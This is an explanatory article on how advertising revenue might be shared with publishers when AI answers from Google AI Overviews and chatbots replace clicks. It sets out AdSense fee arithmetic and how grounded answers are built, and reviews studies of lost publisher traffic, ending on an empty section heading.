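# Sharing advertising revenue with publishers when AI answers replace clicks

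## How search and AdSense have paid publishers

Sharing advertising revenue from AI answers is a proposed way to pay websites for the material that search engines and chatbots use to write replies. An AI answer is text that such a service writes in response to a question, either above a list of links or in place of one. Google produces AI answers in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in AI Mode, its separate conversational search page. Answers are the main product of answer engines such as Perplexity and ChatGPT search. Google and some of its rivals sell advertising beside these answers. Under a revenue share, they would pay a stated fraction of that money to publishers, which here means anyone who runs a website with content, from a national newspaper to a one-person recipe blog.

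The obvious precedent is AdSense, through which Google has placed advertisements on other people's websites since 2003. Site owners get roughly two thirds of what advertisers spend, and Google pays them billions of dollars a year. Whether a similar split could work beside AI answers depends on what AdSense pays for and on the many things Google has never paid for.

### The exchange behind web search

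A search engine's crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads copies of the pages it finds, and the search engine stores their words in an index. When someone types a query, the engine looks up the words, ranks the matching pages and lists them, each with a title, a link and a short extract. Google doesn't pay publishers for the copying or charge them for the listing. A publisher can block the crawler with a few lines in a file called robots.txt, but most have allowed it because the listings send them readers.

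Referral traffic is the visits a site gets from links on other services. The publisher has to earn money from these visits itself, by showing ads, selling subscriptions, or taking a commission when a reader buys something it has recommended. Sites that rely on ads usually measure their earnings by page RPM, the advertising income from a thousand page views. Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)*, a help page for AdSense publishers, defines it as estimated earnings divided by page views, multiplied by 1,000. A site that earned $0.15 from 25 page views has a page RPM of $6. At that rate, 100,000 search visitors a month who open two pages each bring in $1,200. If a third of them stop coming, the site loses $400 a month, provided the rest behave as before and ad prices stay the same.

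An ad-funded publisher's income is its number of visits times the average ad revenue per visit, and Google influences both for a site that depends on search and AdSense. During a two-day fault in Google's ad exchange in January 2026, AdSense publishers reported that their RPM fell by 50 to 90% while traffic held up, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal.

Search engines and publishers never negotiated a price for this exchange. The search engine earned money from its advertisers, and the publisher earned money from its own when users clicked through to its site. In a zero-click search, the user opens no outside website, so the publisher gets nothing, even though the search engine has used its pages and can still show ads. Such searches were common before AI answers, since Google has long shown the weather, sports scores and dictionary definitions directly on the results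 page. AI answers do the same for questions that people used to need an article to answer.

### Where the advertising money goes

People who debate paying publishers often conflate ads on Google's own results pages, ads on a publisher's page, and ads beside the results of a search box that a publisher hosts, although the money is distributed differently in each case.

On Google's results pages, advertisers bid to appear when someone searches for a term such as "running shoes", and an advertiser pays Google if the person clicks its ad. The shoe reviewers and running magazines in the ordinary results may get a visit, but they get none of the ad money, although their pages are part of the reason the person came to Google. Search advertising is by far the largest of Google's advertising businesses, and Google has never routinely shared revenue from it with the listed sites.

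AdSense for content places ads on the publisher's own pages. When a reader arrives at the running magazine's page, Google fills the ad space there and splits the money with the magazine. *The AdSense revenue share* (2010), the post in which Google first disclosed the programme's rates, puts the publisher's share at 68% worldwide, unchanged since the launch in 2003. Large publishers could negotiate their own terms.

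AdSense for Search is less familiar but closer to the present problem. A publisher puts a Google search box on its site. When a visitor searches there, Google shows ads next to the results and shares the ad revenue with the publisher. Google said in the same 2010 post that the publisher's share was 51%, and had been since Google raised it in 2005. Google justified the lower share by the cost of building the search engine and advertising system that the publisher gets to use.

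That 51% is the last rate Google published for AdSense for Search, in 2010, so it may be out of date as a benchmark. Google's current help page, *AdSense revenue share*, gives no figure for the product. Google notes there that it does not disclose the share for every AdSense product and that rates vary with the cost of running each one. The new revenue share structure that Google announced in November 2023 applies only to AdSense for content, according to its *FAQs about AdSense updating its revenue share structure*.

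AdSense for Search places ads beside material that Google has assembled from other people's sites, as an AI answer with ads would, but the 51% of revenue that Google shares goes to the site hosting the search box. The sites in the results get no more than they would on Google's own page. Google pays the host for bringing it a visitor with a question, and would pay the same if the host published nothing of its own. Google has since extended the product to some AI chatbots, where the chatbot company takes the host's place. The websites whose pages inform the chatbot's reply, like the sites listed in search results, are not part of the contract.

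### One AdSense payment from slot to payout

If a gardening site joins AdSense for content, its owner pastes Google's code into the site's pages to mark out one or more ad slots. When a reader opens an article about tomato blight, the reader's browser sends Google a request to fill the slot, and Google holds an auction among advertisers that want to reach that page or that reader, all while the page is loading.

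Google describes the auction's rules in *About the ad auction*. The advertiser with the highest net bid wins, and the reader sees its ad. Bids are "net" of any adjustments Google may make at its own discretion to "optimize" the auction. Google may also run experiments in which it discounts some bids or changes their priority. If two net bids are equal, Google picks between them at random. It never charges the winner more than it bid. For the gardening site, more bidders mean higher earnings, and each restriction the owner puts on the kinds of ads allowed reduces competition. The owner has to trust Google about the adjustments, since they happen on Google's machines.

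In the early days of display advertising (ads on web pages), sellers mostly ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays an amount set by the runner-up's bid. With bids of $6 and $4 for a thousand views, the $6 bidder wins and pays about $4. AdSense moved to first-price auctions on November 17, 2021, so the same bid would now cost the winner $6. However, advertisers tend to bid lower when they know they will pay their full bid. Google expected the average effect on publishers' earnings to be neutral, and reported a neutral to slightly positive effect when it had made the same switch in Ad Manager, its product for larger publishers. The change covered AdSense for content, video and games, but not AdSense for Search.

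Then come the fees. Until the reform, Google took its cut in a single transaction: the advertiser paid a dollar, the publisher received 68 cents. Taylor (2023), in *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*, announced that the company would divide the cut into one fee for the buying side and another for the selling side. Most small advertisers buy through Google Ads, the company's own buying tool, which keeps 15% of the advertiser's spending on average. The publisher receives 80% of what is left. For one dollar:

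- Google Ads keeps 15 cents, leaving 85.
- AdSense keeps 20% of the 85 cents, which is 17 cents.
- The publisher gets the other 68 cents.

Publishers keep 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of each dollar advertisers spend. Google keeps 32 cents across the two fees, the same as before, and Taylor expected publishers' earnings to stay the same. The fees were separated to make them easier to compare with those of competitors. Many websites sell ad space through several systems at once, and a single combined fee is hard to compare with a competitor's fee for only half of the job.

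When an advertiser uses another company's buying tool, the publisher still gets 80% of what remains after that company's fee, but Google neither sets nor sees the fee. The publisher would get 72 cents of the advertiser's dollar if the fee were 10%, and 60 cents if it were 25%. The familiar 68% is therefore an average for purchases through Google Ads, and there is no fixed figure for purchases through other companies' tools.

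Some sites join AdSense through what Google calls a platform partner, which takes a further share after Google has taken its own. If the partner's share were 10%, the publisher's 68 cents would fall to a little over 61. Otherwise, the percentages do not depend on where the publisher is, and Google does not average them across publishers. Google adds up the earnings over the month and pays once the balance passes a minimum.

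In its 2010 post, Google asked publishers to look at total revenue as well as the percentage they receive. A publisher with $100 of AdSense advertising on its site gets $68. A rival network that offers 80% but finds only $50 of advertising for the same site pays $40. Google had an interest in making this point because rivals were advertising higher percentages, but the point is correct. It applies equally to an AI company that offers publishers a large share of the revenue from a small advertising business.

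### From clicks to views

Advertisers pay for web advertising in two main ways. CPC, cost per click, is the price of one click on an ad. CPM, cost per mille, is the price of a thousand views, or impressions. To compare an ad that sells by the click with one that sells by the view, the trade converts the click price into an effective CPM, or eCPM:

eCPM = CPC × share of views that lead to a click × 1,000

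An advertiser that pays $0.50 per click for an ad that 1% of viewers click effectively pays $5 per thousand views.

For most of its history AdSense paid publishers mainly by the click, so two sites with the same number of readers and the same advertisers could earn very different sums if one site's readers clicked more. Some ads were exceptions from early on. Dewey (2006), writing for Google's publisher support team, explained that advertisers who chose particular sites for their ads bid per thousand views, so the click rate did not affect those ads' eCPM.

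Taylor announced the end of that arrangement together with the new fee structure. From early 2024, AdSense would pay by the impression, the standard elsewhere in display advertising. Many advertisers continued to pay Google by the click or by a later action, such as a purchase. Because the buying tool collects on one basis and pays on another, its fee is 15% only on average.

Suppose Google's system predicts that a thousand views of the above advertiser's ad will bring ten clicks, worth $5. Under payment by the impression, the publisher gets 68% of that, or $3.40, however many people click. If only six people click, the advertiser owes $3 and Google Ads loses money on this batch. The publisher would have received $2.04 under the old system. If fourteen people click, the advertiser owes $7, and the publisher would have received $4.76 under the old system. Over many batches, the differences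 should cancel out if the predictions are good. A site whose readers persistently click less than predicted cannot expect to keep the advantage, because the system will lower its predictions and the bids will fall.

The change also makes AdSense's ad RPM more informative. Google's *Ad RPM* defines it as earnings per thousand ad impressions, so £180 from 45,000 impressions gives an ad RPM of £4. Page RPM is earnings per thousand page views. A page with three filled slots, each earning $3.40 per thousand views, has a page RPM of $10.20. An RPM quoted without explanation is worth checking, because the two measures can differ by a factor of three or more on a page with several ads.

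Payment by the impression is the more convenient starting point for AI answers. The platform would only have to record that an ad appeared beside an answer, which every advertising system already does, and publishers could earn without any clicks.

### How little of Google's advertising is shared

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its advertising revenue under three headings. "Google Search & other" covers ads on Google's results pages and in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. YouTube ads have their own heading. "Google Network" covers ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps through AdSense, Ad Manager and, for mobile apps, AdMob. Google shares Network revenue with website publishers as standard, but not Search & other revenue.

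Google Network brought in $7.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 1% less than a year earlier, according to the trade news site PPC Land. *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, put Google's total advertising revenue for the third quarter at $82.0 billion. The "search and other" category brought in $63.35 billion of that, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and YouTube brought in $11.2 billion, according to Cobb's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Subtracting both from the total gives a fair estimate of Network's third-quarter revenue, about $7.5 billion.

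| Google advertising revenue, billions of dollars | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search & other | 63.3 | 63.35 |
| YouTube ads | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Google Network | 7.3 | about 7.5 (by subtraction) |
| All Google advertising | 81.6 | 82.0 |

Network revenue is about 9% of Google's advertising revenue, and Google keeps part of it. If the AdSense rate of 68% had applied to all of it, publishers and app makers would have received about $5 billion of the second quarter's $7.3 billion, or 6% of Google's advertising revenue. This is a simplification, because AdMob and Ad Manager have their own terms. Websites alone received less, because some of the money is for ads in apps.

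Alphabet also reports traffic acquisition costs, which are what Google pays other companies for bringing it searches and ad space. These were $16.4 billion in the third quarter, a fifth of advertising revenue. Only part of that went to Network publishers, because the total also includes payments to browser and phone makers for sending their users' searches to Google. Sites that host an AdSense search box are also paid for sending searches.

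The shared part is also shrinking relative to the rest. Network made up about 12% of Google's ad revenue in the first quarter of 2024 and roughly 9% two years later, according to Search Engine Journal. Over those two years, quarterly revenue from "Search and other" rose from $46.2 billion to $60.4 billion, while Network revenue fell to $6.97 billion, below $7 billion for the first time.

Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports figures from Alphabet's quarterly filing with the US securities regulator that help explain its third-quarter revenue. Paid clicks on Google's own properties rose 8% from a year earlier and the average cost per click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in Search revenue. On the Network side, impressions fell 14% and the price per impression rose 14%, so the two changes almost cancelled out. Within the Network, AdMob grew and AdSense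 shrank, so revenue shifted from websites to apps even though the total barely changed.

AI answers may explain the missing impressions. According to PPC Land, people who find what they need in an AI Overview have less reason to open the page behind it, so the page shows fewer ads and both the publisher and Google's Network lose revenue. The 14% drop is consistent with this account, but also with publishers moving their ad slots to competing exchanges. There is some reason to suspect that a shift like this played a part. Search Engine Journal reports that programmatic advertising in the United States, meaning all ad space that software buys and sells automatically, grew by 20.5% in 2025 to $162.4 billion. The comparison is loose because that figure includes video and apps as well as articles on websites, but advertisers were spending more on automated ads while Google's Network was not growing.

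Google has a financial incentive to keep readers on its own pages. It keeps about a third of the ad money when a reader clicks through to a site with AdSense, but has no publisher to pay when the reader sees an ad on Google's page. Google can therefore lose a good deal of Network revenue and still be better off if even a modest part of the advertising moves to its own pages.

### How a grounded AI answer is made

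AI answers come from a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. On its own, the model draws on what training stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. That information may be out of date, and the model cannot reliably trace a fact to the page it came from.

The usual remedy is grounding, in which the service retrieves web pages when the user asks a question and the model writes its answer from them. If someone wants a cheap two-person tent that stands up to heavy rain, the service first turns the question into one or more search queries, which might cover tent reviews, waterproof ratings and current prices. A search index returns candidate pages, and a ranking system selects some of them, often cutting each one down to a few relevant passages. Software then places these passages in the model's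 input with the user's question and an instruction to rely on them. The model writes the reply, and the service adds links to sources. To identify the sources, either the model marks them as it writes, or a separate program later matches sentences in the answer with passages that support them.

This process starts with much the same search index that produced the old list of links, built from the same crawling. The passages now go to the model first, and the reader gets the model's version of them.

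None of these steps measures how much each source contributed to the answer. If the model receives eight passages, its answer may link to only four. One of the unlinked passages may have steered the model away from a bad recommendation, and a linked page may have added nothing that the model would not have written from its training alone. The training text shaped every sentence but does not appear among the sources. Attribution, which means estimating how much each source contributed to an AI answer, requires a separate calculation, and the links are at best a rough substitute for it.

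### What AdSense relies on

Each AdSense ad sits on a single page, which requests the ad and gets the credit for it. Google does not have to work out which part of the page drew the reader. An AI answer has no single page to credit. A tent recommendation, for example, can draw on three reviews, a manufacturer's table, a price list and training data that nobody can itemise to divide the revenue.

The page also has one owner, or at least one account to pay. If a magazine owes money to a freelance writer or a photo agency, it pays them out of its 68 cents under contracts that do not involve Google. With an AI answer, the platform has to divide the money among the contributors itself. If it split the same 68 cents equally among eight sources, a reviewer who spent a week testing a dozen tents would get 8.5 cents, the same as a shop whose page confirmed a price. Several of the eight may also have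 taken their facts from a ninth site that the search never retrieved.

Counting ad views is less of an obstacle. A platform can record a view of an ad beside an AI answer as easily as one on a web page, and advertisers will insist that it does. On a publisher's site, the number of ad views shows what that publisher earned, but beside an AI answer it only determines the total to be divided among the sources. Many answers also carry no ads, even though their sources contributed just as much, so a platform would have to decide whether a page that helps answer a question about tents should earn more than one that helps answer a question about grief.

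Finally, a publisher can leave AdSense without losing its place in Google's search results. The owner of the gardening site can delete the code and sell the space through another network. Google therefore has to offer terms that compare well with other networks', and its help page describes the revenue share as extremely competitive. Leaving an AI answer is harder because Google built AI Overviews on the crawl that also feeds its ordinary search results, so a publisher that blocked the crawler to stay out of the summaries would have lost its search traffic too. Separate controls can ease that problem, but they don't give the publisher the bargaining power it has in AdSense. If the reviewer with the dozen tents withdraws, the model can still write a somewhat worse answer from the remaining reviews, and the platform keeps the ad space on its own page.

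## How many visits AI answers take from publishers

Compensating publishers for lost visits requires an estimate of how many visits they lose to AI answers. Publishers' traffic figures aren't enough on their own, because a site can lose visitors from Google for many reasons. Google may have changed its ranking, a quiet news year may have followed an election, or readers may have taken their questions to ChatGPT. Comparing searches with and without an AI Overview doesn't help much either, because Google tends to put overviews on questions that a few sentences can answer, and people might have clicked less after those searches even without an overview.

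Random assignment gets around both problems, and one research team has managed it.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) wrote a Chrome extension that could remove AI Overviews from Google's results pages. They recruited US participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 ended up in the experiment, according to PPC Land. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer. Each took part for two weeks between January 7 and February 10, 2026.

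The extension changed nothing for 396 people chosen at random. For another 374, it removed the overview whenever Google showed one and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they probably didn't behave differently because of the experiment.

Google produced an AI overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when a browser extension hid it. The overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 72%. In June, Agarwal and Sen revised the paper with slightly larger estimates of 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches.

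Two checks support the result. On searches where Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66 times per search, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. When Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups after the first two weeks, people who started seeing overviews clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

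An overview at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them, reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews further down made no difference, though Google chooses the position, so the searches themselves may have differed. The first ordinary result lost the most, dropping from 0.23 clicks to 0.12. Agarwal and Sen found a clear effect only for informational searches, in which people want to learn something. These made up 71% of all searches. They found no measurable effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, but those samples were small.

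The 38% applies only to searches with an overview. Over all searches, people clicked an average of 0.64 times per search with overviews hidden and 0.52 times with overviews shown, a drop of 19%. Some of that gap comes from searches that had no overview in either group, and that part is probably due to chance. If we count only the loss from searches with overviews, the drop is 0.42 × 0.24, or about 0.10 clicks per search over all searches, which is 16% of 0.64. Overviews therefore seem to have reduced these users' clicks to websites by about a sixth.

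This assumes that people search equally often with and without overviews. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference, but their estimate is imprecise. People who saw overviews averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, five more than people who didn't, and the margin of error on that difference was about 17 searches in either direction. Overviews could therefore be encouraging a fair amount of extra searching that the experiment didn't detect.

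Hiding the overviews did not make people less satisfied. Both groups rated Google 4.0 out of 5 overall, and their ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it were also nearly the same. This is some evidence against the view that publishers lose visits because the overviews make search better. However, a rating of Google as a whole could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

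People in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search, about a third less than the 0.53 in the group with ordinary Google, according to PPC Land's account of the revised paper. The rate was lower even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which should raise the AI Mode figure. Overall satisfaction was only 2.9 out of 5. Many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may not be typical, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

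The experiment was also limited to desktop computers and to volunteers who were active internet users and take surveys for money. It lasted two weeks, which is too short to show whether people who get used to AI answers eventually stop thinking of certain websites. And removing the overview doesn't quite recreate the Google of 2023, which often answered simple questions at the top of the page with a passage copied from a website.

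### Evidence from ordinary browsing

Wikipedia offers the next best evidence because it exists in many languages and publishes its traffic. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare search-engine visits to about half a million English articles with those to the German versions of the same articles. Roughly 40% of the English articles' readers are in the United States.

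Before the rollout, the average English article received 4,222 search visits a month. From May to December 2024 it received 3,559, or 84.3% of the earlier number. Visits to the German versions fell to 89.2% of their earlier number. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 94.5%, so English search visits fell about 5.5% beyond the effect of anything that also reduced German visits. The same calculation with French articles gives 4.8%. Attributing the whole 16% fall on English Wikipedia to overviews would therefore overstate their effect about threefold.

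The Wikipedia estimate is far below 38% partly because it includes many searches that never showed an overview. Most of the readers were outside the United States, and in 2024 Google showed overviews on only some searches. If American readers accounted for the entire loss, their search visits would have fallen by 12 to 14%, which is close to the one sixth found in the experiment. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that Wikipedia may lose less than other sites. Their method also works only if English and German traffic would have followed the same trend without overviews, an assumption the experiment doesn't need.

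The most frequently quoted figure comes from a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). The study recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

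Chapekis and colleagues checked whether longer queries, queries phrased as questions or individual users' habits could explain the difference. The difference remained, but they say their data can't establish a cause. They collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, after the searches had taken place, so they must have misclassified some pages where Google had since added or dropped an overview. Random errors like these would normally make the gap look smaller than it was. Google has dismissed the Pew figures, saying that the method was flawed and the queries were unrepresentative.

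Companies that sell search marketing have much larger datasets, but cruder comparisons. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, used 300,000 search terms from Ahrefs, a maker of search marketing software. Half of them triggered an overview in December 2025, and the other half were informational terms that did not. Law looked at the click-through rate of the top result, meaning the share of its appearances that led to a click:

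| Click-through rate of the top result | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that later triggered an overview | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Informational terms without an overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |

Law assumed that without overviews, the first group would have declined in proportion to the second, to 3.7%. The actual figure of 1.6% is 58% lower. The same method gave a loss of 34.5% in an earlier Ahrefs study, which covered a one-year gap. The assumption is doubtful because Google shows overviews for terms that it can answer well in a short text. ChatGPT can answer those too, so people may have lost interest in the links for reasons unrelated to overviews.

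The steep decline partly reversed in early 2026 in data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, whose *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 brands and 5.47 million queries. On queries with an AI overview, the click-through rate for the brands' pages fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then recovered to 2.4% by February 2026. On queries without an overview, it rose from 2.8% to 3.8% over the whole period. Seer had predicted that the decline would continue, but now thinks the worst may be over. The evidence for a recovery is limited, since it comes from two months of data on one agency's clients.

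Another problem with Seer's figures is that the agency checked which queries had an overview at the end of the period and applied that label to all the earlier months. In January 2025, the labeled queries had a higher click-through rate than the others, perhaps because many of them did not show an overview yet.

A lower click-through rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer visits. In Seer's data, the rate for pages cited in AI overviews halved between September and October 2025, from 2.52% to 1.21%. The number of clicks barely changed, from 398,798 to 400,271, because Google showed the pages about twice as often.

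### Why the percentages differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each percentage measures.

| Source | What it measures | Fewer clicks or visits |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen, June version | All results, searches with an overview | 39.8% |
| Agarwal and Sen, April version | First result only, overview at the top | about 48% |
| Agarwal and Sen, April version | All results, all searches | 16 to 19% |
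| Chapekis and colleagues | All results, with and without an overview | 47% |
| Law | First result only, informational terms | 58% (earlier 34.5%) |
| Seer Interactive, February 2026 | Clients' pages, with and without an overview | 37% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | All search visits to English Wikipedia, 2024 | about 5% |

The top result loses the largest share of its clicks. In Law's data, the loss shrinks from 58% in first place to 39% in fourth and 19% in tenth, so a study of top results will give a higher figure than one that counts every click on the page. Law also looked only at informational searches, while Agarwal and Sen included all searches, even those for a specific website. When Agarwal and Sen restrict their results to the first position, they get 48%, which narrows the gap with Law's figure to ten percentage points.

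The highest numbers tend to come from single publishers. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the largest drop in click-through rate, not the share of visits the company lost.

A revenue-sharing scheme that pays publishers for each AI answer would start from the loss of visits on searches that show an AI overview, about 40%. A publisher that wants to know how much its Google audience has shrunk needs the loss across all searches, which depends heavily on how often Google shows overviews.

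Google has been showing overviews on a growing share of searches, although the figures come from different samples. Overviews appeared on 18% of searches in the Pew panel in March 2025. Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search* reports that the president of the search software company Semrush put the share at a third of all searches in October 2025. In the experiment in January 2026, it was about 42%. Even if each overview takes no more clicks than before, the total loss grows as Google shows more of them.

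### What publishers have lost in total

The broadest figures come from Chartbeat, whose software thousands of publishers use to measure their audience. Between December 2024 and December 2025, page views from Google Search fell by 34% and those from Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones, fell by 15%, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The University of Oxford reports that the Reuters Institute, using Chartbeat data for more than 2,500 news sites, found a 33% fall in search traffic in the year to November 2025.

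The decline has since become steeper. In September, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported on a year-on-year fall of 40%. In November, the American publisher Ziff Davis said that its visits from Google's unpaid results were down by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Seer saw the decline level off among its clients early in the year, but this has apparently not happened for publishers as a group.

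Small sites have lost the largest share of their visits from search engines. Over two years, these visits fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% for those with 10,000 to 100,000, and by 22% for larger ones. Axios suggests that well-known publishers have more readers who visit them directly. A hobby site about aquariums has few such readers, because most people find it by searching Google for an answer.

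These losses are in search traffic. Total readership has held up better. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year without a big election. Visits from apps, emails and publishers' own pages made up some of the difference. Growth in these other sources also lowers search's share of page views, even when search sends as many readers as before. That share was 12% for North American publishers in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026).

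Trade bodies have reported smaller losses, mostly because their figures are older. Digital Content Next, whose members include the New York Times and Condé Nast, asked 19 of its members about their Google referrals over eight weeks in May and June 2025. The median fall from a year earlier was 10%, with 7% for news brands and 14% for the others. Most members reported falls of between 1% and 25%, and the headline of Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* uses the top of that range.

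The UK Association of Online Publishers published its own study in July 2026, but the data come from the first half of 2025. It covers eight large publishing groups and 10.8 billion page views. Reeves (2026) reports in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that referrals from Google fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters. The prediction in the title assumes the same percentage fall in each of the next nine quarters, which would leave referrals at about 52% of their second-quarter level by the third quarter of 2027. One quarter's change is a weak basis for this prediction, particularly because the study compares winter with spring. Traffic to travel pages rose by 22% and to sports pages by 37%, probably more because of the time of year than because of Google.

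### How much of the loss AI answers explain

A rough calculation suggests that overviews caused only part of the 34% fall that Chartbeat measured. If an overview removes 40% of clicks wherever it appears, and searches with overviews would otherwise bring as many clicks as other searches, then overviews on 18% of searches, as in March 2025, reduce Google's clicks to websites by 7%. Overviews on 42% of searches, as in January 2026, reduce them by 17%. The increase in overviews between those dates would therefore lower clicks by about 10%, less than a third of the fall that Chartbeat measured over a similar period.

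This estimate is only accurate to an order of magnitude. Chartbeat covers sites worldwide, mostly publishers rather than the shops and company pages that also appear in Google's results, and many of their readers use phones. A site that relies on explanations and how-to articles will lose more than average, since Google showed overviews on 53% of informational searches in the experiment. The experiment may also understate the long-run loss, because people's habits take longer than two weeks to change. But overviews would have to hurt publishers several times as much as they hurt websites in general to account for the whole decline.

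Some of the remainder is probably due to AI answers from other companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research that found that people who start using chatbots search the web less. When someone asks ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google, publishers lose a visit that studies of overviews don't count. Google earns nothing from that question, so OpenAI would have to pay the publishers' share.

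Google's ordinary ranking changes also affect publishers' traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that visits from search to news sites were stable until May 2024 and declined afterwards. Google introduced overviews that month, but it also made a major update to its ranking system that August, and traffic figures alone can't separate the effects of the two. Other losses began too early for overviews to have caused them. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and Google didn't launch overviews in the United States until about two years into that period. Law's figures also suggest other causes, since the top result's click-through rate almost halved on search terms without an overview.

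The differences between subjects are better evidence that AI answers take visits from publishers than the totals are. In the UK study, Google referrals to how-to guides fell by more than 20%, and how-to articles about food and drink lost 54%. Opinion pieces gained 4%, interviews gained 1% and product reviews were almost flat. The consultancy Define Media Group found that clicks from search had fallen by 42% since Google expanded AI overviews in May 2025, while breaking-news traffic grew by 103% between November 2024 and early 2026, according to MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows*. Google often puts links to news stories at the top of searches for breaking news instead of an overview. AI summaries would explain why recipes lost so many more visits than opinion columns, whereas a general loss of interest in websites would not obviously do so.

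### Google's reply

Google disputes that its AI features have reduced traffic to the web as a whole. Reid (2025), the company's head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total unpaid clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid argued that people were searching more and asking longer questions, which made up for the searches that ended without a click. Reid also said traffic was moving between sites, towards forums, videos and podcasts, but gave no figures for any of these claims.

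The claim about the total could well have been true when Reid made it in August 2025. The experiment is too imprecise to rule out that overviews lower clicks per search by only 7%, and Google would then need just 8% more searches to make up the loss. With overviews on 42% of searches, it would need about 20% more. Even if the total is stable, publishers could still lose visits if the clicks now go to Reddit. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found more comments and more active users in Reddit communities after overviews arrived.

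In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that, according to independent data from Chartbeat, Google traffic to 565 American and British news sites had been stable over the previous few years. Those numbers included Discover, which sends readers to articles without a search, so growth there could hide a decline in search traffic. Similarweb, which estimates traffic for the whole web, had already found that worldwide search traffic fell 15% in a year, according to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). Chartbeat's later figures for search alone showed traffic to publishers down by a third and then by 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report of stability.

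Google also argues that the clicks it still sends are better. Reid defined "quality clicks" as those after which people don't quickly return to the results page, and said that Google was sending slightly more of them than before. In 2026 Reid said that overviews remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, picks up a fact and leaves. Search Engine Journal notes that Google hasn't released data to support this either.

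Agarwal and Sen tested whether overviews mainly remove the shortest visits. About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds in both the group with overviews and the group without them. If overviews had removed 40 of every 100 visits, starting with the shortest, hardly any of the remaining 60 would have been that short. In both groups, around four in ten clicks led back to the results page, and the time people spent on the websites did not differ measurably. On these measures, the visits that overviews removed were about as good as those that remained.

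Some version of Google's claim could still be true, because Agarwal and Sen did not measure purchases or subscriptions, and the remaining visitors might be more likely to pay for something. The argument is weaker for a site funded by advertising, because it can earn money from a short visit as long as the ads have time to load.

### What chatbots send back

ChatGPT and other chatbots also link to websites, and their referrals are growing quickly. In Chartbeat's data, page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, though from almost nothing. All chatbots together still accounted for less than 1% of the page views that other services sent to publishers.

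Visits from chatbots would have to earn far more than ordinary ones to make up for lost search traffic. Some marketers argue that these visitors are worth more because the chatbot has answered their simpler questions before they arrive. A site that used to get 30 of every 100 referred page views from Google Search and then lost a third of them is ten page views short, and chatbots send it less than one. Each chatbot visit would have to earn more than ten times as much as an ordinary one to close the gap.

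The limited engagement data Chartbeat has released shows no such difference for news. Axios reports that news and media sites get the most total page views from AI platforms but the lowest engagement per article, perhaps because people only open the articles to check a fact. Sites with practical advice, such as on health or gardening, tend to get more page views per article from chatbots. Overviews can also replace these kinds of pages most easily, so chatbots may be restoring a small part of the visits that some of them have lost to Google's answers.

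## The advertising sold beside AI answers

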